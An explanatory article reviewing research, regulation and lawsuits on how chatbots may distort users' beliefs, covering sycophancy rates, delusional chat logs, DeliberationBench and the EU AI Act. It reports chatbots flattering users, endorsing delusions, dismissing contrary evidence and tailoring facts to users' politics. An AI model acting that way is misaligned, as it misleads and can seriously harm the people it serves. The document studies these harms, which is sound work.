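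In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screening step also threw out about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe. If it did the same in the main sample, the true rates are about 13% higher than the reported ones.

### False positives when cases are rare

When researchers are looking for something rare, even a small error rate can make most of the positive results false. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

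Suppose that 400 out of a million conversations have severe potential, and a judge correctly flags 360 of them. Suppose it also wrongly flags just 0.04% of the other 999,600, or about 400. It would report about 760 severe cases, or 0.076%, the same as the published rate. But more than half of those cases would be false alarms, and the true rate would be 0.04%.

Nobody knows whether the real judge was better or worse than this. For signs of actual distortion, the researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples. They argue that a judge prone to false positives would have wrongly flagged many conversations. The judge flagged only 0.048% of conversations, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that. But this doesn't limit the share of flags that were wrong. All 720 could be mistakes, although this is very unlikely.

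Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would settle the matter, but privacy prevents this for ordinary chats. Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down share the full conversation with Anthropic, so researchers could at least check a few hundred flagged cases among those.

### Why actual distortion may be more common

Other errors lower the estimate of actual distortion. It counts only users who revealed in the same conversation that they had taken on a false belief, so it misses someone who leaves the chat convinced and confronts a neighbour the next day. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person whose suspicion grew slowly over fifty chats. For these reasons, they regard their figures as a probable lower bound.

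That is likely but not certain, because false positives have the opposite effect. The signs are also ambiguous. Users in this category said things like "this makes so much sense" and "you've opened my eyes", and some ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. But some of these users may have held the belief just as firmly before the chat.

The ratings also cover only some of the ways harm can occur. The vitamin E reply would probably count as mild at most, because everything in it was true and the instructions generally treat an omission as less serious than active agreement. A conversation in which a user believes a fluent wrong answer about tax law and says thank you may not show any of the signs. The 0.076% is therefore best read as an estimate of how often Claude strongly endorsed an unfounded belief, and is weak evidence of how often its users were misled in other ways.

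### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down to study trends. The share with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The rise began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, continuing over several months instead of jumping on the release date. A shift towards riskier topics explains only part of it, because rates also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

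Better models could by themselves raise the share of rated conversations that have distortion potential. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 400 are complaints about failed tasks and 30 have distortion potential. If a new model eliminates the failures and nothing else changes, the share with distortion potential rises from 3% to 5%, because users now rate only 600 conversations. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of Claude to the next, which makes it less likely that the models' behaviour explains the whole increase.

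### Users liked the conversations that could mislead them

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. This held for each of the three kinds of potential, and the pattern was similar across topics.

Users' approval fell well below average when there were signs that they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the chatbot wrote and regretting it, but it stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted a false belief. People can regret a message once they see how the other person reacts, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to be dissatisfied with the chatbot that confirmed it.

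User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of this kind of safety. A company that tracked only approval would count some of these conversations as successes, and asking users again a month later would help only if they had discovered the error by then. The evidence is limited because people who leave ratings are not typical of users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more sceptical reply. Still, the result is consistent with experiments in which people trusted a chatbot more, and were more eager to use it again, when it agreed with them.

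Approval matters even more when developers use it to train chatbots, often with a preference model that predicts which reply people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets. Selecting from more answers barely changed how common disempowering replies were. The preference model therefore did not show users' apparent preference for such replies, but it did not reduce them either. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which may have made the result less clear.

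### Chat logs from people with delusional beliefs

A sample of ordinary conversations contains few of the worst cases, and privacy rules prevent anyone from reading them closely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses complete logs from 19 people, 391,562 messages in total. Some had responded to a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group, and journalists referred a few. Where the model was known, 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

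A chatbot can make it harder for users to correct a false belief. One user in the logs became convinced that the chatbot was sentient, then showed it articles and the views of people they knew that suggested otherwise. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others wanted to suppress. Another user came to believe, because of the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, that they could see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. The consequences could be grave, and one of the 19 users died by suicide.

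The researchers created 28 labels for messages and had a Gemini model apply them. The model labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. It labeled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as claiming that the user or their ideas had grand significance, and 21.2% as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient.

These percentages need care for several reasons:

- *Selection.* The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so the presence of delusions in all 19 is not a finding.
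- *Uneven logs.* One person supplied 31% of the messages, and two people supplied 48%.
- *Broad labels.* The paper says in one place that over 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic and in another that over 80% were. Both figures count messages that merely summarise what the user said, which a good tutor also does.
- *False positives.* In a check on 280 random messages, the model applied a label to 49, and most human raters agreed on only 19 of them. The raters applied the label to 25 messages in all, so the model's count was nearly twice theirs.

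The researchers read every message the model had flagged with the two most sensitive labels. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

### What logs cannot show about causes

A chatbot's flattery may have caused these users' delusions, or users who were already becoming deluded may have elicited it. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They note at the start that such messages could promote long conversations or result from heavy use, but they conclude that relationship themes "promoted" long conversations, which their analysis can't establish.

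The study also has no comparison group. Without logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm, it is unclear whether a 37.5% rate of claims of grand significance is unusual. If those users received the same praise just as often, the praise alone can't explain why only some people became deluded.

Some of the same researchers used the 19 people's logs to test who was influencing whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Users had the stronger immediate effect, but the chatbot's effect on them faded more slowly.

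The researchers call this kind of prediction necessary but not sufficient for a causal effect. They describe a rival account in which the delusions would have developed much the same way whatever the chatbot said, just as people once built delusions around radio and television. For example, a user who is sleeping less each night and growing more unwell might send a strange message on Monday, which the chatbot plays along with, and stranger messages on Tuesday. The chatbot's reply would predict Tuesday's messages even if lack of sleep was the whole cause. The analysis accounts for the user's earlier messages but classifies them only as delusional or not, so it can't detect a belief that was already getting stronger.

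The labelling could also create a false link. The model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it. If a chatbot had just endorsed a delusion, the model might have labelled an ambiguous reply like "exactly" as delusional too. When the model labelled a user's message as delusional, human raters agreed only 67% of the time, but the analysis treats every label as correct.

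An experiment designed to produce delusions would be unethical, but a company that has made its chatbot less sycophantic could give the update to a random half of its users first. If the old version strongly endorsed unfounded beliefs in 0.076% of conversations and the new one did so half as often, about 62,000 conversations per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company would still have to ask users about their beliefs to learn whether those with the new version had more accurate ones.

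## How can harm be measured where there is no agreed truth?

Researchers can detect some harm even where there is no agreed truth. They can score the factual parts of a contested question, check whether a chatbot tells people on opposite sides different things, and compare its influence with that of a fair discussion. None of these methods can show that a person's values got worse. This matters because people ask chatbots about politics, morals and relationships.

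A user who asks about raising the US minimum wage to $20 an hour may want to know several things:

- *Will Congress pass it by 2030?* Nobody knows yet, but in time everyone will.
- *How many jobs would it cost?* This has a true answer, but economists disagree about it and may never settle it.
- *Is it worth costing some people their jobs to raise other people's pay?* This is a question of value, and two people could agree on every fact and still answer it differently.

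A typical opinion survey combines factual beliefs and values in a single answer. If a user's support for a policy rises from 4 to 7 out of 10, they may expect fewer job losses, or they may mind them less. Asking about each separately would show which had changed, and researchers could eventually score at least some of the factual beliefs for accuracy.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) assigned some participants to a model with a deontological outlook, which judges acts by duties and rules more than by consequences. Their average scores for that outlook at three successive measurements were −0.23, 0.60 and 0.37. The change is measurable, but there is no agreed correct answer for judging whether 0.37 is a better score than −0.23.

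### Five possible standards

Researchers can score forecasts once the outcomes are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) scored three older models on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.161 to 0.183, compared with 0.084 for the site's community. Researchers could use the same method to compare the forecasts users make before and after a conversation with a chatbot. But the chatbot may be obsolete by the time the outcomes are known, and many personal questions never resolve. For example, someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice won't find out how staying would have gone.

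Expert consensus is quicker, and where it is strong it works almost as well as an answer key. Where experts are split, their views can show only that a user who is 99% sure is probably too sure. Experts also have no special authority on questions of value. An economist may know more than a shop worker about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, but not about whether the higher wage is worth losing those jobs.

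A third standard is the user's own considered view. A month after people discuss a question with a chatbot, researchers could show them the best arguments on each side and ask whether they still endorse their conclusion. This test fits because *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) is concerned with people's capacity to hold beliefs for reasons they recognise as their own. But the paper also warns that people may respond less to reasons while still feeling that they formed their beliefs themselves. If the chatbot shaped what now seems reasonable to them, it also partly shaped their later endorsement.

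Researchers could also ask users to state the opposing case and have people who hold the opposing view grade it. That would help to interpret results like those in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), where 59% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31% after a balanced one. If the people who changed their minds could explain both sides, they probably learned something, but if they could no longer explain their old view, the chatbot may just have worn them down. However, a user could explain both sides well and still judge them poorly.

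The last standard is comparison with a fair process. Researchers ask whether a chatbot moves people's views in the same direction as a discussion that most people would accept as fair, so they don't have to decide which conclusion is right.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its fair process. In such a poll, a representative sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and then states its views again. The benchmark draws on four US polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. The polls cover 65 proposals in 12 topics, of which six concern taxes, benefits, voting and energy and six concern how chatbots should behave.

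The researchers then asked 4,088 Americans to rate their support, from 0 to 10, for the proposals in one topic before and after talking to a chatbot. Each person got one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed their topic, and the rest formed a control group that discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone. Conversations about the topics lasted ten minutes on average.

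About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the US policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, though some of that movement is normal variation between two answers to the same question.

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average shift after chatbot conversations with the average shift in the deliberative poll. The two shifts were positively correlated for both the policy questions (*p* = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (*p* = 0.01). The control group showed no significant correlation, so talking to a chatbot about something else doesn't explain the result. The correlation remained significant within groups defined by political party and by initial attitude.

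A *p*-value doesn't show how close the match was. The supplement to *DeliberationBench* lists 29 policy proposals and 36 proposals about chatbots. If each counted as an independent observation, these *p*-values would correspond to correlations of a little over 0.4, which would leave about four fifths of the variation between proposals unexplained. This estimate is rough because proposals within a topic are related. Hewitt and colleagues point out that noise in both sets of data probably makes the match look weaker than it is.

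Here too, users' approval was a poor guide to a chatbot's effect. Participants rated DeepSeek's model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable and gave GPT-5 significantly lower marks on most of these qualities, but the six models did not differ significantly in how they changed people's views.

### The same average with a different effect

On the US policy questions, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinion grew slightly after the conversations, but not significantly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots did not bring people closer together, but they did not test this.

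An average shift can't reveal such a difference. Suppose half of the participants start at 7 out of 10 on a proposal and half start at 3:

| | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| After deliberation | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| After a flattering chatbot | 8.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6 |

Deliberation and the chatbot both raise average support by half a point, so they would match perfectly in the main comparison. The subgroup results matter because they would show that the two affect supporters and opponents differently.

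It is also unclear how much a fair process should narrow the range of opinion. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed two large deliberative polls spanning 32 countries and found that participants' opinions converged on some issues and diverged on others. Among people who only answered the surveys, opinions consistently converged.

The benchmark's creators warn developers not to train models to score well on it. A chatbot could get a nearly perfect score by pushing every user towards the known result of each poll, without any fair discussion. In their plain-language account, *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that a correlation of one is not the ideal. They are concerned by a correlation of zero, and more so by a negative correlation. They want other tests used alongside the benchmark because a chatbot could move people the "right"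 way with faulty arguments.

A chatbot may also have good reason to depart from the polls. If solar power has become much cheaper since the 2021 poll on energy, a well-informed chatbot should shift people's views differently than that poll did. And the comparison assumes that another random sample of citizens would have shifted in much the same way.

### A check that needs no answer key

For factual questions, some harm is measurable before anyone knows the answer. Suppose 100 users are each 50% sure that a $20 minimum wage would cost more than a million jobs. Half tell a chatbot that they support the rise and half that they oppose it, and it gives each side the estimate they would like to hear. Supporters end up 20% sure of the claim and opponents 80% sure. If the claim is true, the average Brier score is

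(0.8² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.34,

and if it is false, the score is the same. Everyone started at 0.25, so the chatbot has made the group less accurate whatever the truth turns out to be. In general,

average Brier score = (average confidence − truth)² + variance of confidence.

If a chatbot leaves average confidence unchanged but spreads users further apart, the group's average score must get worse. (This doesn't apply to the spread of opinion in DeliberationBench, because support for a policy isn't a probability.)

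*AI Pandering* suggests that the problem is real. In the study, language models played users with various political views in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts depending on the user's apparent ideology, and moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how much real people's beliefs would have diverged.

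The check can't detect a chatbot that misleads everyone in the same direction, such as one that tells all 100 users that the job losses will be zero.

### Who decides what a good belief is?

If developers train chatbots to meet a standard, whoever chose the standard influences what millions of people believe. Philosophers discuss a similar worry about epistemic paternalism. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* tentatively defines this as interfering intentionally and significantly with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. Goldman opened the debate in 1991 and thought some cases were justified. In a standard example, a judge keeps evidence from jurors who would probably give it too much weight.

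Measuring the beliefs of willing participants does not interfere with anyone's inquiry, but using the results to change what a chatbot tells people might. Jackson counts controlling the order in which people see evidence and influencing how they weigh it as possible forms of paternalism, so a chatbot could be paternalistic without saying anything false or hiding any facts.

Consent weakens the objection that correcting users is paternalistic. On Jackson's account, an author doesn't act paternalistically towards a student who happens to pick up their book in a library, because the student chose to read it. Chatbot users have likewise chosen to ask, and have arguably agreed to hear evidence they may not like. It is much harder to argue that they have agreed to steering they don't know about. Marchal and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to explore the flat-Earth theory and may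 find corrections pedantic. Correcting that user imposes very little because the facts are settled, far less than steering someone towards a view on the minimum wage.

The objection also applies to the Brier score. Jackson notes that writers on paternalism often assume that true belief is the only thing with epistemic value in itself, which other philosophers dispute. Someone who values understanding might prefer a chatbot that leaves them 70% sure and able to explain why over one that leaves them 90% sure and right.

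Measuring calibration or process only partly frees evaluators from deciding which conclusions are right. Calibration is scored against correct answers, so it can't be measured on questions of value. Someone must also choose the questions, and a test that covers the benefits of immigration but not its costs could miss a chatbot that misleads people only about the costs.

Assessing process instead of truth also requires judgment calls. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of whether chatbots gave balanced answers on controversial political matters. The analysis found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered both left- and right-leaning ones. To call an answer unbalanced, evaluators must decide what a balanced one would be, and giving both sides equal space would mislead people on settled questions such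 as the shape of the Earth. Researchers who count manipulative cues must likewise decide when an appeal to fear is a fair warning. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts must choose what goes into a deliberative poll's briefing materials, and that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy.

People who disagree about the minimum wage can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't invent a study or give supporters and opponents different estimates of job losses. A test limited to rules like these would be hard to accuse of bias, but it would miss a good deal, including misleading omissions. The vitamin E reply invented nothing and could have been given to every user. To fault it, an evaluator has to judge that the missing trial mattered, and on political questions people often disagree about which missing facts matter.

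### When many users move together

Some harm may be visible only across a group. Suppose 100 people estimate a city's future population, and their errors are independent and typically about 10%. These errors mostly cancel, so the average of the estimates is typically off by only about 1%. If everyone instead adopts the estimate of a chatbot that is typically off by 5%, each person's typical error falls from 10% to 5%, but the typical error of the average rises from 1% to 5%. Scoring users one at a time would show only the improvement.

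Asking several chatbots may not restore the variety. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Spiro reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors and concludes that they act like one oracle. That correlation is inflated because the models' errors all depend on the same outcomes. If half of the events happen, two forecasters who independently pick random probabilities between 40% and 60% will have errors with a correlation of about 0.99. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

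There is less evidence that people are converging. Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and found no detectable shift towards the models' forecasts after accounting for movement towards the truth. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before the launch with the first ones after 1 February 2023, by which time few forecasters could have come to rely on a chatbot.

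Studies disagree about whether chatbots bring people's political views closer together. *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch's analysis in the Financial Times, found that leading chatbots steer people away from extreme positions and towards moderate views closer to those of experts. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis questionable at best. *AI Pandering* found instead that chatbots move towards their users' views, which would keep people apart. DeliberationBench measured real people's views and found that they did not converge after a single conversation.

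Convergence could also build up slowly, as chatbots learn from users and users learn from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a group of people who each collect their own evidence and also consult one AI, which learns from all of them. Users treat the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly repeats their own. They therefore count the same evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their inflated confidence. If the AI gives each person's belief a weight of *a*, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of *b*, the group settles on a false answer whenever

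number of people × *a* × *b* > 1.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The model leaves out fact-checking and any knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere, both of which could break the loop.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this in 837,989 real conversations with older GPT models. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards when new versions arrived, which fits the hypothesis, but the researchers call this early-stage evidence. The concepts in users' messages are also an imperfect measure of their beliefs, since two users can discuss abortion in the same terms and disagree completely.

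Convergence may even be a good sign. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), groups converged more during a discussion when their members had first reflected with an AI than when they had prepared in other ways, perhaps because they listened to one another better. To tell shared learning from shared error, researchers would need to ask questions with known answers and randomise whole groups, such as school classes or teams of forecasters. In some groups everyone would use the same chatbot, in some members would use a mixture, and in some nobody would use one. The researchers would then score each group's average answer as well as each member's.

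## Which laws and company policies treat this as a harm?

EU law and the policies of the main AI developers treat some forms of this as a harm, but none of them limits how much a chatbot may reduce the accuracy of its users' beliefs. The EU bans manipulation that leads to significant harm, and an EU code commits developers of the most advanced models to test for it. Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulative ability. OpenAI and Anthropic have written instructions about respecting users' judgement, but these don't specify a test result that would stop a release.

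### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain AI practices outright. A marked-up version of the law, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the current text. Point (a) bans an AI system if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
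3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. Significant harm to someone results, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that, under the draft guidelines, it is enough that the AI system deploys the techniques, even if nobody at the company meant to deceive.

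The second condition comes close to impaired belief formation, but causing a false belief isn't enough to break the law. The man who asked about vitamin E makes no harmful decision unless he buys the capsules, and even then it would be hard to call three true sentences a purposefully deceptive technique. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives much cruder examples, such as chatbots that promote self-harm or incentivise violence.

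Point (b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm. It might cover a chatbot that encourages a psychotic user's delusions, but only if a court accepted that the illness was a disability and that agreeing with the user was exploitation.

Article 5 doesn't require any particular measurement or set a numerical threshold for "significant". Its third condition depends on what the person would otherwise have done, which studies can estimate with a comparison group. A randomised trial could show how often a chatbot changes decisions, but not whether it changed a particular complainant's decision.

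The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from July 2026, left points (a) and (b) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the spread of such systems as the reason for amending Article 5. The bans have applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

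### What the EU code commits developers to test

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The independent experts who led the drafting expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

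Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the chapter requires every signatory to assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The chapter defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Distorted beliefs can therefore count even if nobody acts on them, which makes the Code broader than Article 5. But "strategic" and "targeting" suggest a deliberate campaign, so a chatbot that flatters millions of users into error without anyone planning it fits the definition poorly. Developers might have to consider such a chatbot under public mental health instead, which the chapter also lists among the risks to look for.

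A signatory must test its model with state-of-the-art methods, such as benchmarks, simulations and "human uplift studies", which compare what people can do with and without an AI. The chapter doesn't require any particular method, but it does require scientific rigour and, with some exceptions, additional tests by independent outsiders. The company then compares the results with risk tiers that it has defined itself. These tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't yet reached. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

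So the Code requires a measurement and a response, but each company chooses its own test and limit. The tiers must also be based mainly on a model's capabilities, and sycophancy is more a tendency than a capability. The AI Act counts a risk as "systemic" only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Agreeing with a deluded user doesn't require such capabilities. Most of the identified messages in the delusional chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied came from conversations with GPT-4o, now an old model.

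### What the developers' policies say

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold, which the company called exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. The framework does not quantify "substantially". When a model reaches the threshold, the company reviews the safeguards before public release.

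DeepMind tests this on people. Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the results that the company published with Gemini 3 Pro. Someone still has to judge how a changed preference between two invented supplements relates to severe harm in real life. The researchers describe standards for evaluating manipulation as "still nascent".

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria for the dangerous capabilities it tracks closely. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed. The last is the most likely, because beliefs usually change gradually and people can correct them.

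Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion risks before release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace that tracking: the Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company said it would continue to study persuasion, but under that framework no result on persuasion could hold back a model's release.

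The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, two of which bear directly on users' beliefs. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

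OpenAI uses the Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and doesn't claim that its models meet it perfectly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That matters here because difficult cases are common, such as deciding how hard to push back when a user is sure that a colleague left her off an email on purpose.

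Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses to train Claude, covers users' independent thinking in the most detail. It instructs Claude to influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to be careful about promoting its own views, because a model that talks to so many people could affect a whole society. It allows reliance that users would endorse on reflection, and it aims for people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it. This is close to Hardwig and Goldman's standard for sensible reliance on human experts. But the constitution doesn't specify how to measure any of this. Researchers, some of them at Anthropic, have estimated how often Claude's conversations could distort users' beliefs, but the constitution doesn't specify what rate would be too high.

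| | Measurement required | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | None specified | A banned technique that distorts a decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| EU Code of Practice | State-of-the-art tests, chosen by the company | A risk the company finds unacceptable under its own tiers |
| DeepMind's framework | Tests of manipulative ability, including experiments on people | Reaching the threshold, which leads to a review of safeguards |
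| OpenAI's 2025 framework | None for persuasion | Nothing |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | No pass mark | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's constitution | No pass mark | Nothing specified |

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abusing that trust by reinforcing users' delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping to plan violent attacks. The states also allege that ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests for safety, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

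OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It said no system can be perfect, but it would build more safeguards with experts' help and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. The reply addresses the claims about children more directly than the claims about delusions. Fortune reports that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

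The states are suing under consumer protection laws, so they can argue that OpenAI deceived its customers about safety without having to measure how ChatGPT affects the average user's beliefs. The claims about delusions are harder to establish, because a transcript can show that ChatGPT told someone their neighbours were plotting against them, but not that the person would otherwise have stayed well.

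Suits like these can lead to binding duties before anyone agrees on how to measure the harm. In August, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety protections on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state.

### Small effects on many people and severe effects on a few

A regulator who wanted to set a numerical limit would first have to decide which kind of harm to limit. Suppose two chatbots each have a billion users. The first makes every user's beliefs very slightly less accurate. The second has no effect on most users but leaves one in 100,000 with a severe delusion.

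| | Slight effect on everyone | Severe effect on a few |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 1 billion | 10,000 |
| Worsening of each affected person's Brier score | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Average worsening across all users | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| Statistic that reveals it | Difference in average scores | Rate of severe cases |

Measured by the average, the first chatbot does 200 times as much damage. But a worsening of 0.001 is equivalent to someone's confidence in a true claim falling from 70% to 69.8%, and most people would consider 10,000 severe delusions far worse. A limit on the average would allow the second chatbot, and a limit on severe cases would allow the first.

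Both effects are too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. A trial would need about 350,000 people per group to detect an average worsening of 0.001, under the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size calculation. Under the "rule of three" for rare events, if none of *n* people suffers the harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. A trial of 10,000 people with no severe cases therefore can't rule out a rate of 0.03%, or 300,000 people in a billion. Trials may also screen out the people most at risk.

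A company with a billion users could run the large trial by giving a short quiz to a random sample of them. To measure how often severe cases occur, it would have to monitor conversations and investigate reports of harm, then compare the rate with the rate among similar people who don't use the chatbot.

Akbulut and colleagues point out that slight effects can add up to serious harm. Suppose a chatbot persuades 180,000 men, or 0.018% of a billion users, to take vitamin E at the dose used in the SELECT trial and for as long as its participants did. NCI's figures imply about 2,000 extra prostate cancers over seven years. If those count as grave injuries, the total would reach OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, although the average user's beliefs would hardly have changed.

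The AI Act's definition of systemic risk allows small harms to be added up across many users, because it includes a model's reach. Its definition of a "serious incident" is less suitable because it covers only deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. Making a million users' beliefs slightly less accurate would not count.

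### Should the limits be binding?

Supporters of binding limits can point out that companies are free to drop voluntary ones, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Competition is unlikely to fix the problem, since users gave above-average ratings to the conversations most likely to distort their beliefs. Waiting for perfect data also has a downside, and under the Code's preamble, precaution is appropriate where the science doesn't yet allow a complete assessment.

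The EU's new ban on "nudification" apps shows that a law can work without measuring the effect on each victim. A developer breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system's design and it lacks adequate safeguards, even if it never intended the system to make them. Legislators could write a similar rule for chatbots that reliably tell people with persecutory delusions that they are right. Regulators could test a chatbot by having such conversations with it themselves. This rule would be harder to enforce than the image ban, because an inspector can recognise a forbidden image at once but can't always tell whether a user's neighbour really is spying on them.

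The main argument against binding limits is that researchers have yet to show that manipulative cues or automated scores reliably predict harm to real users. A cap on persuasive power would also restrict debunking, since the same models increased some people's belief in conspiracy theories and reduced others'. Developers might comply with a limit by making chatbots hedge or refuse to answer, which would send some users to worse sources.

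These are good reasons not to limit changes in belief yet, but they are much weaker objections to compulsory testing. A law could require developers above a certain size to run trials with a prescribed comparison condition, score participants' beliefs against known answers, and publish the results. Regulators could then review several years of results before setting any limit.
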